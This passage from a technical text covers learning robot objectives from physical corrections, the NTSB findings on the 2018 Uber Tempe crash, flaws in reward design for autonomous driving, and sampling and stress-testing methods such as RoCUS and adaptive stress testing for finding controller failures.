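A person can also supply the missing information by taking hold of the robot while it works. Suppose an arm carries a mug too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. Engineers usually treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its original path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong.

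Their robot's reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is $\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)$. The vector $\Phi$ lists features of the motion, such as the mug's height or its distance from a laptop, and $\theta$ holds their weights. When someone pushes, the program spreads the effect of the push smoothly over the planned trajectory $\xi_R$. The result, $\xi_H$, is an estimate of the trajectory the person wants. The program then changes the weights by

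$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

and plans the rest of the movement again. If the feature is the mug's average height, its weight is zero and the push lowers the mug from 40 cm to 30 cm, then with $\alpha=0.05$ the new weight is −0.5. From then on, lower trajectories earn more reward.

Ten people tried this on a real arm with seven joints. They had to make it hold a cup upright, carry it lower and keep it away from a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact than an arm that returned to its old path, and its motion was closer to the target. When asked whether the robot understood what they wanted, people gave the learning arm an average of 5.1 out of 7 and the other arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable.

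The method relies on an assumption stated in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), that people push the robot only when its objective is incorrect. This is a little doubtful given the finding that people correct competent robots more readily than incompetent ones. In the experiment, Bajcsy and colleagues also gave the arm the right features for each task, so it only had to learn their weights.

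### Corrections that no feature explains

Suppose the arm has a feature for the distance to the table but none for the cup's tilt. Someone twists the gripper to straighten the cup, and the twist also moves it down a little. The program concludes that the person wants the cup lower. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for signs of this mistake in how efficiently the person pushed. For each correction they calculate

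$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\big)},$$

where $u_H$ is the push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on human effort. A high value means that the known features explain the correction well.

For example, suppose someone pushes with a strength of 10, mostly sideways, when a downward push of 3 would have lowered the cup just as far. The squares of these strengths differ by 91. If the person had pushed almost straight down, and a push of 9.5 would have been enough, the squares would differ by 9.75 and $\hat\beta$ would be more than nine times as high.

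The program converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the known features explain the correction, and scales the change in the weights by it, so a push has nearly its full effect when those features explain it well and almost none when they explain it poorly. In an example with the tilted cup, the older rule made the arm's path oscillate, while the new one kept it smooth. When 12 people each corrected the arm, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher for corrections that involved a known feature. The other corrections still changed the known features noticeably, so the older rule would have changed the weights wrongly in response.

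Using full demonstrations from another 12 people, Bobu and colleagues found two situations that confuse the method. In the first, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to stay away from a laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid it, and including them lowered the program's confidence.

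In the second situation, the robot did have the relevant feature. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole path, so the best demonstration would lower the cup to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked to the robot like a poor demonstration. Low confidence can therefore mean that a feature is missing, or that the designer defined a feature differently from how people think of it.

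When confidence is low, the robot can ignore the correction or stop and ask for clarification. Neither gives the robot a feature for tilt, so the cup stays crooked until someone adds one.

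## The Tempe crash and the price of a collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Its designers had also made it wait before braking hard in case the alarm was false, which suited ordinary driving but made this emergency worse.

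### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 71 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how the software classified her from then on.

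| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
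| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever it changed an object's type, it discarded the past positions. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers nearly 6 m in the first 4.1 seconds of the table, so the full history would have shown Herzberg crossing the road. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

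The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the way, and avoiding a collision would have taken a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, which the software defined as an emergency. It then began what Uber called action suppression, withholding braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

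After the wait, the car would brake up to the two limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. At Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

Removing the wait alone would have helped only a little. If jerk stays at its limit $j$, the speed lost after a time $t$ is

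$$\Delta v=\tfrac12\,j\,t^2.$$

With $j=5$ m/s³ and $t=1.2$ s, the car would have lost 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h, and would still have been doing about 56 km/h. Deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. After the crash Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, with which the car would have slowed to about 37 km/h at the same spot. These rough figures ignore the slight slowing already under way for a planned turn, but they suggest that the limit on jerk mattered more than the wait.

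A car can avoid a pedestrian by slowing down without stopping, because this gives the person more time to get clear. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo simulated how its system would have reacted to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

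### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

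The investigators also listed contributing causes at Uber, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. The company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The investigators named two other contributing factors: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

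The braking rule and the operator's inattention made each other more dangerous, because the rule relied on the operator to act during the one second when the software did nothing. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the video that would have shown her looking down. The company also trained operators to expect jaywalkers, although its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of jaywalking.

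Uber may also have wanted a smoother ride. Business Insider reported later in 2018, citing unnamed employees and internal emails, that managers were pressing for one before a demonstration for Uber's chief executive. The NTSB's findings mention no such pressure. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the wait because of false alarms, and its test cars had carried no passengers since November 2017. The two accounts could both be true, since braking hard for a false alarm is both uncomfortable and risky, but the official findings support only the concern about false alarms.

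### When most alarms are false

Uber's cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times before the crash. Suppose one trip in 1,000 contains a real emergency, and the software detects 99% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. In 50,000 trips it would raise about 50 real alarms and 500 false ones, so only 9% of alarms would be real even though the detector is fairly good.

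Suppose a one-second wait resolves 95% of the false alarms. Needless hard stops fall from 500 to 25, which will look like a great improvement to anyone who judges the software by its hard stops. But the car also travels about 20 m further before braking in each of the 50 real emergencies.

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the extra harm that waiting does in a real emergency and $F$ the harm of a needless hard stop. Braking at once is better if

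$$pH>(1-p)F.$$

With the numbers above, this holds if $H$ is more than about ten times $F$. If real emergencies occurred on only one trip in 100,000, $H$ would have to be about 1,000 times $F$. A death is far more than 1,000 times as bad as a jolt, but a needless stop can also cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

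A car can also brake gently while it checks. Braking at a steady 3 m/s² for one second would take 11 km/h off its speed, so a false alarm would cause only a mild slowdown. Uber eventually removed the wait and reported no increase in false alarms. However, its cars were by then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, which gave them more time to react to unexpected hazards.

### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

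A driver trained by reinforcement learning need not have an explicit rule about waiting, but its reward still sets a penalty for a collision. Smoothness penalties apply at every step, whereas the collision term applies only in a crash, so that term has to be large to affect the total much. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding out how large it is in practice.

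They compare three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip, without discounting. If a car that sets off succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and parking score the same on average when

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

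This value of $p$ is the indifference point. Any safer driver scores better by driving, and any more dangerous one by staying parked.

For example, Isele and colleagues published a reward in 2018 for teaching cars to cross junctions. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing covers 20 m in 4 seconds, which is 20 steps, so it scores $1-0.2=0.8$. A crash halfway scores $-10-0.1=-10.1$. A car that stays put until the time limit of 20 seconds scores −1. Rearranging the equation gives the number of successes per crash at the indifference point:

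$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}=\frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+1}\approx5.06.$$

Adding the half-trip that ends in the crash brings the total to 5.56 trips of 20 m, or about 110 m. A car that crashes that often gets the same reward as one that never moves.

The result depends on details that have little to do with safety, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in scenes where obstacles hid the traffic. With that limit, staying put would score −3, and if nothing else changed, the indifference point would be one crash every 47 m. A longer limit increases the total time penalty for staying put, so the car can crash more often before moving scores worse than waiting.

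Knox and colleagues examined ten published driving rewards in detail, and for nine of them could compare the score for crashing halfway through a trip with the score for staying parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher, so under those seven, driving beats parking however often the car crashes. One of the seven came from the original paper on CARLA, the simulator in which the Tartu policy ran its red lights. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that drives 500 m and then crashes scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

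All nine rewards allowed more frequent crashes than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest had an indifference point of about one crash per kilometre, 2,000 times the estimated rate for that driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard hardly applies.

An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. The CARLA reward gives 1,003 for completing a 1 km trip, about twice the score for crashing halfway, so it still favours avoiding a collision whenever the car can do so and carry on. The self-play reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues gives 1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, which puts its indifference point at one crash per arrival, yet their policies crashed in only a few per cent of attempts. How heavily the reward penalises a crash matters when the car has to give something up to stay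 safe, for example by waiting, turning back or not setting out in a snowstorm.

### Why the penalty can't simply go up

The obvious correction is a bigger penalty. If the junction reward charged $C$ for a collision instead of 10, the number of successes per crash at the indifference point would be

$$\frac{C-0.9}{1.8}.$$

$C$ would have to be about 75 million for a car crossing 20 m junctions to match the American drivers' average of one reported crash per 829,000 km. This standard is demanding because junctions are more dangerous than most stretches of road, but even a much lower standard would need a penalty in the thousands or millions.

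A car at the start of training might crash in half its attempts. With a penalty of 75 million, setting off would score about −37 million on average, while staying put would score −1. Training therefore teaches the car not to move, which is the right choice for such a bad driver but gives it no practice, so it never improves enough to make driving the better choice. Driving scores better than staying put once the car crashes in fewer than about one attempt in six with the original penalty of 10, but fewer than one in 41 million with the larger penalty.

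Designers can avoid this by lowering the penalty until the car drives, but the reward then reflects what is tolerable from a car that is still learning. Knox and colleagues argue that the penalty for a collision is part of the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a policy that is already competent, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, as CATS does with its smoothness penalty. They did not test either suggestion on a driving task.

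### Tuning a reward until the result looks right

Eight of the teams whose rewards Knox and colleagues studied described their design process. All eight tried a reward, looked at the resulting driving and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. In a wider set of 19 publications, at least 13 rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Such rewards can speed up learning, but they can also favour the wrong behaviour in the situations that matter most. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

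Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the effects of this kind of tuning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then gave 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward, choose a learning algorithm and set its parameters for a simple game.

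In the game, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Simply giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry would have worked, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other incentives.

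Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the game in at least some layouts. Most had rated how good each situation was without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. An agent trained on these values learns to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds reasonable.

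Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Walking there earns $9\times0.3=2.7$ if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way. It can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10, and the thirsty walk back loses 9. The round trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The designer had set a penalty for thirst without checking how often the agent would incur it, and, as with a large collision penalty, the best response was to stay where it was safe.

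The second problem was overfitting, which here means that a reward suits one learning algorithm and fails with others. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward the participants had tried. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted reward when used with one of the algorithms.

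Agents trained on one reward averaged 232,055 points over training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs with each algorithm, the scores were about 139,000 and 15,000. A ranking of 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them changed almost completely under a different discount factor or learning rate.

The study used one toy game and allowed only an hour for design, so we can't infer much about professional teams from the percentages. The mechanism should still apply to them, though. A team that tunes its reward with one algorithm and short training runs may get quite different driving when it switches algorithms or trains the final version for longer, because nobody tested the reward under those conditions.

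Researchers have begun to build tools that check a reward more systematically. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that looks for scenes likely to expose mistakes in a reward, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing scenes at random or by how difficult they looked. In one of the useful scenes, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the reward led the car to crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The score is only as reliable as the preferences the person states, and few people have considered how many needless stops they would accept to prevent one collision.

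### Limits and rankings in place of weights

Sometimes no set of weights can make a reward match people's preferences. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi, but changing the weight on progress changes both averages equally.

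A designer can compare collisions, jolts and delays by expressing them all in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. At that value, a manoeuvre that adds a one in 100 million chance of killing someone has an expected cost of about 12 cents, which the designer can weigh against the value of the time it saves. This gives the designer a public justification for the weight placed on collisions. However, it also requires a price for every jolt and delay, and it treats the passenger who saves the time and the pedestrian who bears the risk as if they were the same person.

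A hard constraint avoids setting a price on collisions. The designer asks for the fastest or most comfortable driving for which

$$P(\text{collision})\le\epsilon,$$

and no saving of time can justify exceeding the limit $\epsilon$. A parked car satisfies the constraint perfectly, so a beginner may still learn not to move. Rare events also make the limit hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in 829,000 km, a company would need about 2.5 million km of driving without a single crash.

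The designer must also decide what the car should do when every option breaks a limit. Uber's software had hard limits, but they applied to deceleration and jerk. When braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gradually. A planner that weighed jerk against the severity of an impact would have braked much harder, because hitting someone at 37 km/h instead of 63 km/h matters far more than stopping smoothly. After the crash, Uber kept limits on braking but let the car brake up to them even when this could not prevent a collision.

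With ranked priorities, the controller compares plans on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. If harm to people came first and comfort second, the car at Tempe would have braked as hard as it could once it recognised the danger. It would also brake hard for all 500 false alarms in the earlier example, since each has some chance of being real. A strict ranking would also choose a two-hour route over a ten-minute one if it cut the collision risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million.

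Designers can soften the ranking by treating all risks below some threshold as equal. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the car would take the ten-minute route. But if that route's risk were 1.1 in a million, the car would reject it for any alternative below the threshold, however long the alternative took. The designer has to choose the threshold, which is much like deciding how much delay to accept to avoid a small risk.

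Designers can also postpone choosing the weights. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the reward terms separate during training and combines them afterwards, and GIGAFLOW's network does something similar by taking the reward weights as an input. This helps when priorities change, for example if fuel becomes more expensive or the car moves to a city with different customs. Someone still has to choose the weights before the car goes on the road, and can use the indifference point to check that choice too.

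## Finding unwanted behaviour by sampling likely situations

Designers who tune a reward until the driving looks right can judge only the situations they watch. A test over thousands of situations covers more, but its average can hide near-collisions. A robot arm that makes 1,000 reaches with an average clearance of 20 cm may have stayed 21 cm from any obstacle in 950 of them and passed within 1 cm of one in the other 50.

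Searching for the worst case has a different drawback, which is that it can find situations the robot is unlikely to meet. Zhou and colleagues imagine a tester who finds that a self-driving car swerves very badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. If the car will drive only in New York City, it would be more useful to know that it swerves a little, at city speeds, when a pedestrian steps towards it. Their method, RoCUS, looks for likely situations that also bring out a behaviour the tester has chosen, whether or not the controller's objective measures it. RoCUS treats the controller as a black box, so it needs only to run the controller and record the trajectory.

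### How RoCUS chooses situations

The tester first specifies a probability distribution $\pi(t)$ that describes how common each task $t$ is. For a reaching arm, a task is a target position; for a robot crossing an arena, it is an arrangement of obstacles. The tester also supplies a behaviour measure $b$, such as average jerk or clearance, and a target value $b^*$.

Almost no task produces exactly the target value, so a search that accepted nothing else would have no hint of where to look. RoCUS therefore relaxes the target and gives every task a weight. For a controller that always does the same thing in the same task, the weight is

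$$w(t)=\pi(t)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(b-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as the behaviour moves away from the target. RoCUS then draws tasks in proportion to their weights with a standard procedure called Metropolis–Hastings sampling:

1. Pick a random task, run the controller and calculate the weight.
2. Change the task slightly, for example by moving the obstacles a little, and calculate the new weight.
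3. Divide the new weight by the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new task. If it is less than 1, move with that probability and otherwise stay.
4. Record the current task, even if it is the same as before, and return to step 2.

If a change is more likely in one direction than in the other, the ratio in step 3 includes a correction. A planner that builds random trees can produce different paths for the same task, so the sampler also varies the planner's random postures. Zhou and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds for each analysis and discarded the first 5,000, which might still have depended on the starting task. This took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with one graphics card.

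When the tester wants the highest possible value of a behaviour rather than a particular number, RoCUS rescales the value to lie between 0 and 1 and aims for 1. An average value becomes 0.5, and a value two standard deviations above it becomes 0.88.

### One decision, with numbers

Suppose a tester is looking for near misses, so the target clearance is 0, and $\sigma$ is 4 cm. In the current arrangement of obstacles the robot's clearance is 6 cm, and a small change to the arrangement makes it 8 cm. If both arrangements are equally common, the ratio of the weights is

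$$\frac{e^{-8^2/32}}{e^{-6^2/32}}=\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-1.125}}\approx0.42.$$

RoCUS draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.30, the sampler moves to the new arrangement, but if it is 0.70, the sampler stays and records the old one again. If the new arrangement were three times as common as the old one, the ratio would be 1.25 and the move would be certain. The sampler may also reject a closer miss if the arrangement is rare. An arrangement with a clearance of 2 cm would have 2.7 times the weight of the current one if both were equally common, but if it were a tenth as common, the ratio would be 0.27.

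The tester sets $\sigma$ indirectly, by picking a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The program then finds the $\sigma$ for which a share $\alpha$ of ordinary tasks has a behaviour value within $\sqrt3\,\sigma$ of the target. In the example, that range extends to 6.9 cm, so $\alpha$ is 0.1 if a tenth of ordinary arrangements lead to a clearance below 6.9 cm. A larger $\alpha$ gives more typical situations with milder behaviour. With $\sigma$ at 8 cm, the ratio for the first move would rise from 0.42 to 0.80. Because $\alpha$ is a share of tasks, it means the same thing for jerk as for clearance, even though their units differ.

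### Two controllers that kept close to obstacles

In the arena, a point-like robot had to cross from the lower left corner to the upper right. Zhou and colleagues sampled obstacle arrangements in which the robot strayed least from a straight line, then mapped where obstacles were more common than usual. For the random-tree planner, the map showed a clear diagonal corridor with obstacles on either side. This was expected, because the planner always tries the straight connection first.

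Sampling showed that the imitation policy tended to pass obstacles on the left and to keep as close to them as its smoothed demonstrations did. An average clearance would have given only slight evidence of the closeness, and none of the tendency to pass on the left. Over ordinary arrangements, the policy's mean clearance was 0.262 in an arena 2.4 units wide, compared with 0.312 for the planner whose paths it had learned from. The policy also got stuck on obstacles in about 10% of runs.

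The third controller was a dynamical system, which steers by a formula and neither learns nor searches. It begins with the velocity that leads straight to the goal. For a round obstacle, the formula splits this velocity into a part along the line through the obstacle's centre and a part at right angles to that line, and multiplies them by

$$1-\frac1\Gamma\quad\text{and}\quad1+\frac1\Gamma$$

respectively. $\Gamma$ is 1 at the obstacle's surface and grows with distance. At the surface the first factor is zero, so the robot can't drive in and slides around the obstacle.

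However, the factors depend only on where the robot is, so they still apply after it has passed the obstacle. Suppose $\Gamma$ is 2 and the goal lies at 45 degrees to the line leading directly away from the obstacle. The factors are 0.5 and 1.5, which turn the robot's heading to about 72 degrees from that line. The robot curls around the back of the obstacle instead of heading straight for the goal. Other researchers had already described this tail effect in a related formula, and designers can modify the formula to remove it. In the sampled arrangements, obstacles were slightly more common than usual at the two ends of the corridor, where the tail effect helped keep the robot near the straight line.

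Both controllers would be risky on a real robot whose movements are imprecise. In the simulation, staying close to obstacles had little downside because a robot that touched one slid along it without friction.

### An arm that succeeded only on the left

Zhou and colleagues also used a dynamical system to steer the seven-jointed arm around its T-shaped divider. The arm reached the target in fewer than 15% of attempts, although the same formula never failed when it moved the hand without the arm attached. Because most attempts failed, the researchers looked for successes instead. They sampled the targets for which the hand finished closest to its goal, and all of these targets were on the left.

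This pointed to the cause, which was that the formula kept only the hand clear of the divider. A separate calculation then found joint angles that would put the hand in the required position, so the forearm or elbow could still catch on the divider's edge. The arm's asymmetry made this more likely on the right. The designers had left 10 cm of clearance at the edges, half the length of the hand. When they raised it to 20 cm, the hand took a wider path and the rest of the arm moved out with it. The successful targets were then spread over both sides.

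Zhou and colleagues report a drastic improvement in the success rate but don't give the new figure. It can't be inferred from the samples, because a controller that succeeded in 20% of attempts on each side would produce the same symmetrical pattern. The wider margin may also put some targets out of reach. The designers had originally decided against treating the hand as a sphere with a radius of about 20 cm because that would have ruled out many targets under the divider.

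A sampler can create its own bias if it gets trapped in one region. RoCUS allowed the sampler's small changes to move a target across the gap between the two sides. Otherwise, a run that started on the left would have found only targets on the left.

### Ordinary and sampled situations compared

The table gives results from the arena. Each cell shows the controller's average over ordinary arrangements, followed by its average over the arrangements RoCUS found. Jerk is in thousandths, and legibility is measured by the stand-in that scores a straight line highest.

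| Behaviour sought | Dynamical system | Imitation policy | Random-tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low jerk | 1.84 → 1.46 | 0.70 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.28 |
| Low clearance | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| High clearance | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Low legibility | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |

The behaviour shifted in the intended direction every time. The dynamical system was jerkier in arrangements chosen for smoothness than the other two controllers were in ordinary ones, so its jerkiness doesn't depend on a few awkward layouts. The imitation policy had the least clearance of the three even in arrangements chosen to give it room, which fits its tendency to stay close to obstacles.

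A simpler way to find such situations is to run the controller on many random tasks and keep the few most extreme cases. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the dynamical system, again looking for the straightest paths. The corridor was barely visible on the map when they used too few runs. When they used too many, the selected cases were all close to the single best one, and the map no longer showed the obstacles at the ends of the corridor. The right number of runs was hard to know in advance.

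They also object that a fixed cut-off gives every selected case equal weight and excludes cases just below it. A tester could avoid this by weighting the random runs with the same bell-shaped curve that RoCUS uses. But the tester would still need 500,000 random runs to collect 5,000 cases from the most extreme 1%, whereas RoCUS made 10,000 runs in each analysis. The real difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, because successive RoCUS samples resemble one another and RoCUS needs some extra runs to set $\sigma$.

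### Searching for a broken rule

Engineers who can state a requirement exactly often use falsification, a search for any situation that breaks it. They write the rule in a formal logic that also provides a score for how close each run came to breaking it. If a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, the score is

$$\rho=120-\max_{0\le t\le20}\text{speed}(t).$$

If the limit is 120, a run that peaks at 119.6 scores 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 scores −0.2, which is a violation. The search is designed to drive the score below zero. *ROVER* (2025) uses scores of this kind to check learned policies for mobile robots.

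In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), a language model searched for rule violations by proposing inputs, receiving the score and trying again. It came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 rules from a 2025 competition for such search tools. Random inputs never broke the speed rule in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best competition entry needed 4.8 simulations on average to break it, and the language model needed one, because it immediately tried full throttle with no braking. A smaller model needed 25.2 simulations when the inputs were identified only by number, but 1.4 when the prompt called them throttle and brake and stated the rule. The main model found no violation of four of the rules, but it had only 100 simulations per attempt.

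Falsification ignores how likely a situation is, so it can find failures in unlikely ones, such as a driver holding the throttle fully open for 20 seconds. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Their search program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It earned a bonus if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and otherwise lost more points the farther apart they had stayed. The program's score also included the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance it chose. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely route to a near-collision scored highest.

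The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling found none in a comparison with equal computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system gave every pilot the same climb rate, so the aircraft converged without separating vertically. This fault arose because the aircraft coordinated in pairs on which should climb. The developers already knew of it and were working on it.

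Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observe that searching for the single most likely failure tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, including crashes that no driver could have avoided. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a policy to steer several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system. Their reward discourages abrupt changes of course because these would make the resulting collisions unrealistic. The trained policy could also test another version of the collision-avoidance system.

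### Sampling many different failures

Other recent methods try to reproduce the whole range of failures in proportion to how often each kind occurs. This is close to using RoCUS with a crash as the chosen behaviour. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car hit another vehicle at a junction. In each round, the model generates a batch of errors, a simulator runs them, and training continues on the 10% of errors that came closest to causing a collision.

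For comparison, they also ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. When the other vehicle came from the same road as the car, 707 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or about one in 688,000. After 16 hours of training on one graphics card, 21% of the diffusion model's samples in this scenario led to a collision. For vehicles from the other three roads, the figure was between 0.5% and 1.6%. The researchers had set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of collisions, so these rates don't describe a real car.

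A method that produces failures more often can still miss many kinds of failure. When the other vehicle came from the opposite road, an older technique called the cross-entropy method produced collisions in 1.3% of samples, compared with 0.5% for the diffusion model. But on a scale where 1 means that the samples capture the full variety of the known collisions, the older technique scored 0.48 and the diffusion model 0.90. The diffusion model's score fell to 0.43 for vehicles from the west, so it can miss many kinds of failure too. A tester can calculate this score only after finding the failures some other way, which took three weeks even for this simple junction.

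*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes an earlier diffusion method that worked on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions but assumed that every run starts from the same situation. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners who test self-driving cars already use samplers related to the one in RoCUS, along with subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of runs come within 5 m of another car, a tenth of those come within 1 m and a tenth of those end in a crash, the crash rate is one in 1,000, and the tester can estimate it without waiting for such a rare event to happen by chance. The practitioners named scenes with very many variables, or dimensions, as the main difficulty.

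### What the tester has to know already

RoCUS can search only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure. If nobody measures following distance, it won't search for tailgating. But the measure doesn't have to match the fault exactly. Zhou and colleagues discovered the imitation policy's two habits while sampling for straight paths, and the arm's trapped elbow while sampling for the hand's distance from its target. In both cases a person had to look at the samples and notice something odd.

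The description of common tasks can also be incomplete. If a tester at Uber had used scenes that never included someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk, no amount of sampling would have revealed the fault behind the Tempe crash.

The simulator is another source of error. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, warn that a failure in simulation may not happen on the real robot, and that a situation that looks safe in simulation may cause a severe failure in reality. Their method runs many cheap simulations and a few expensive real tests. To predict how badly the robot will do in a situation, it calculates

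$$\hat\mu=\bar r+\beta\,(\bar s_{\text{many}}-\bar s_{\text{few}}).$$

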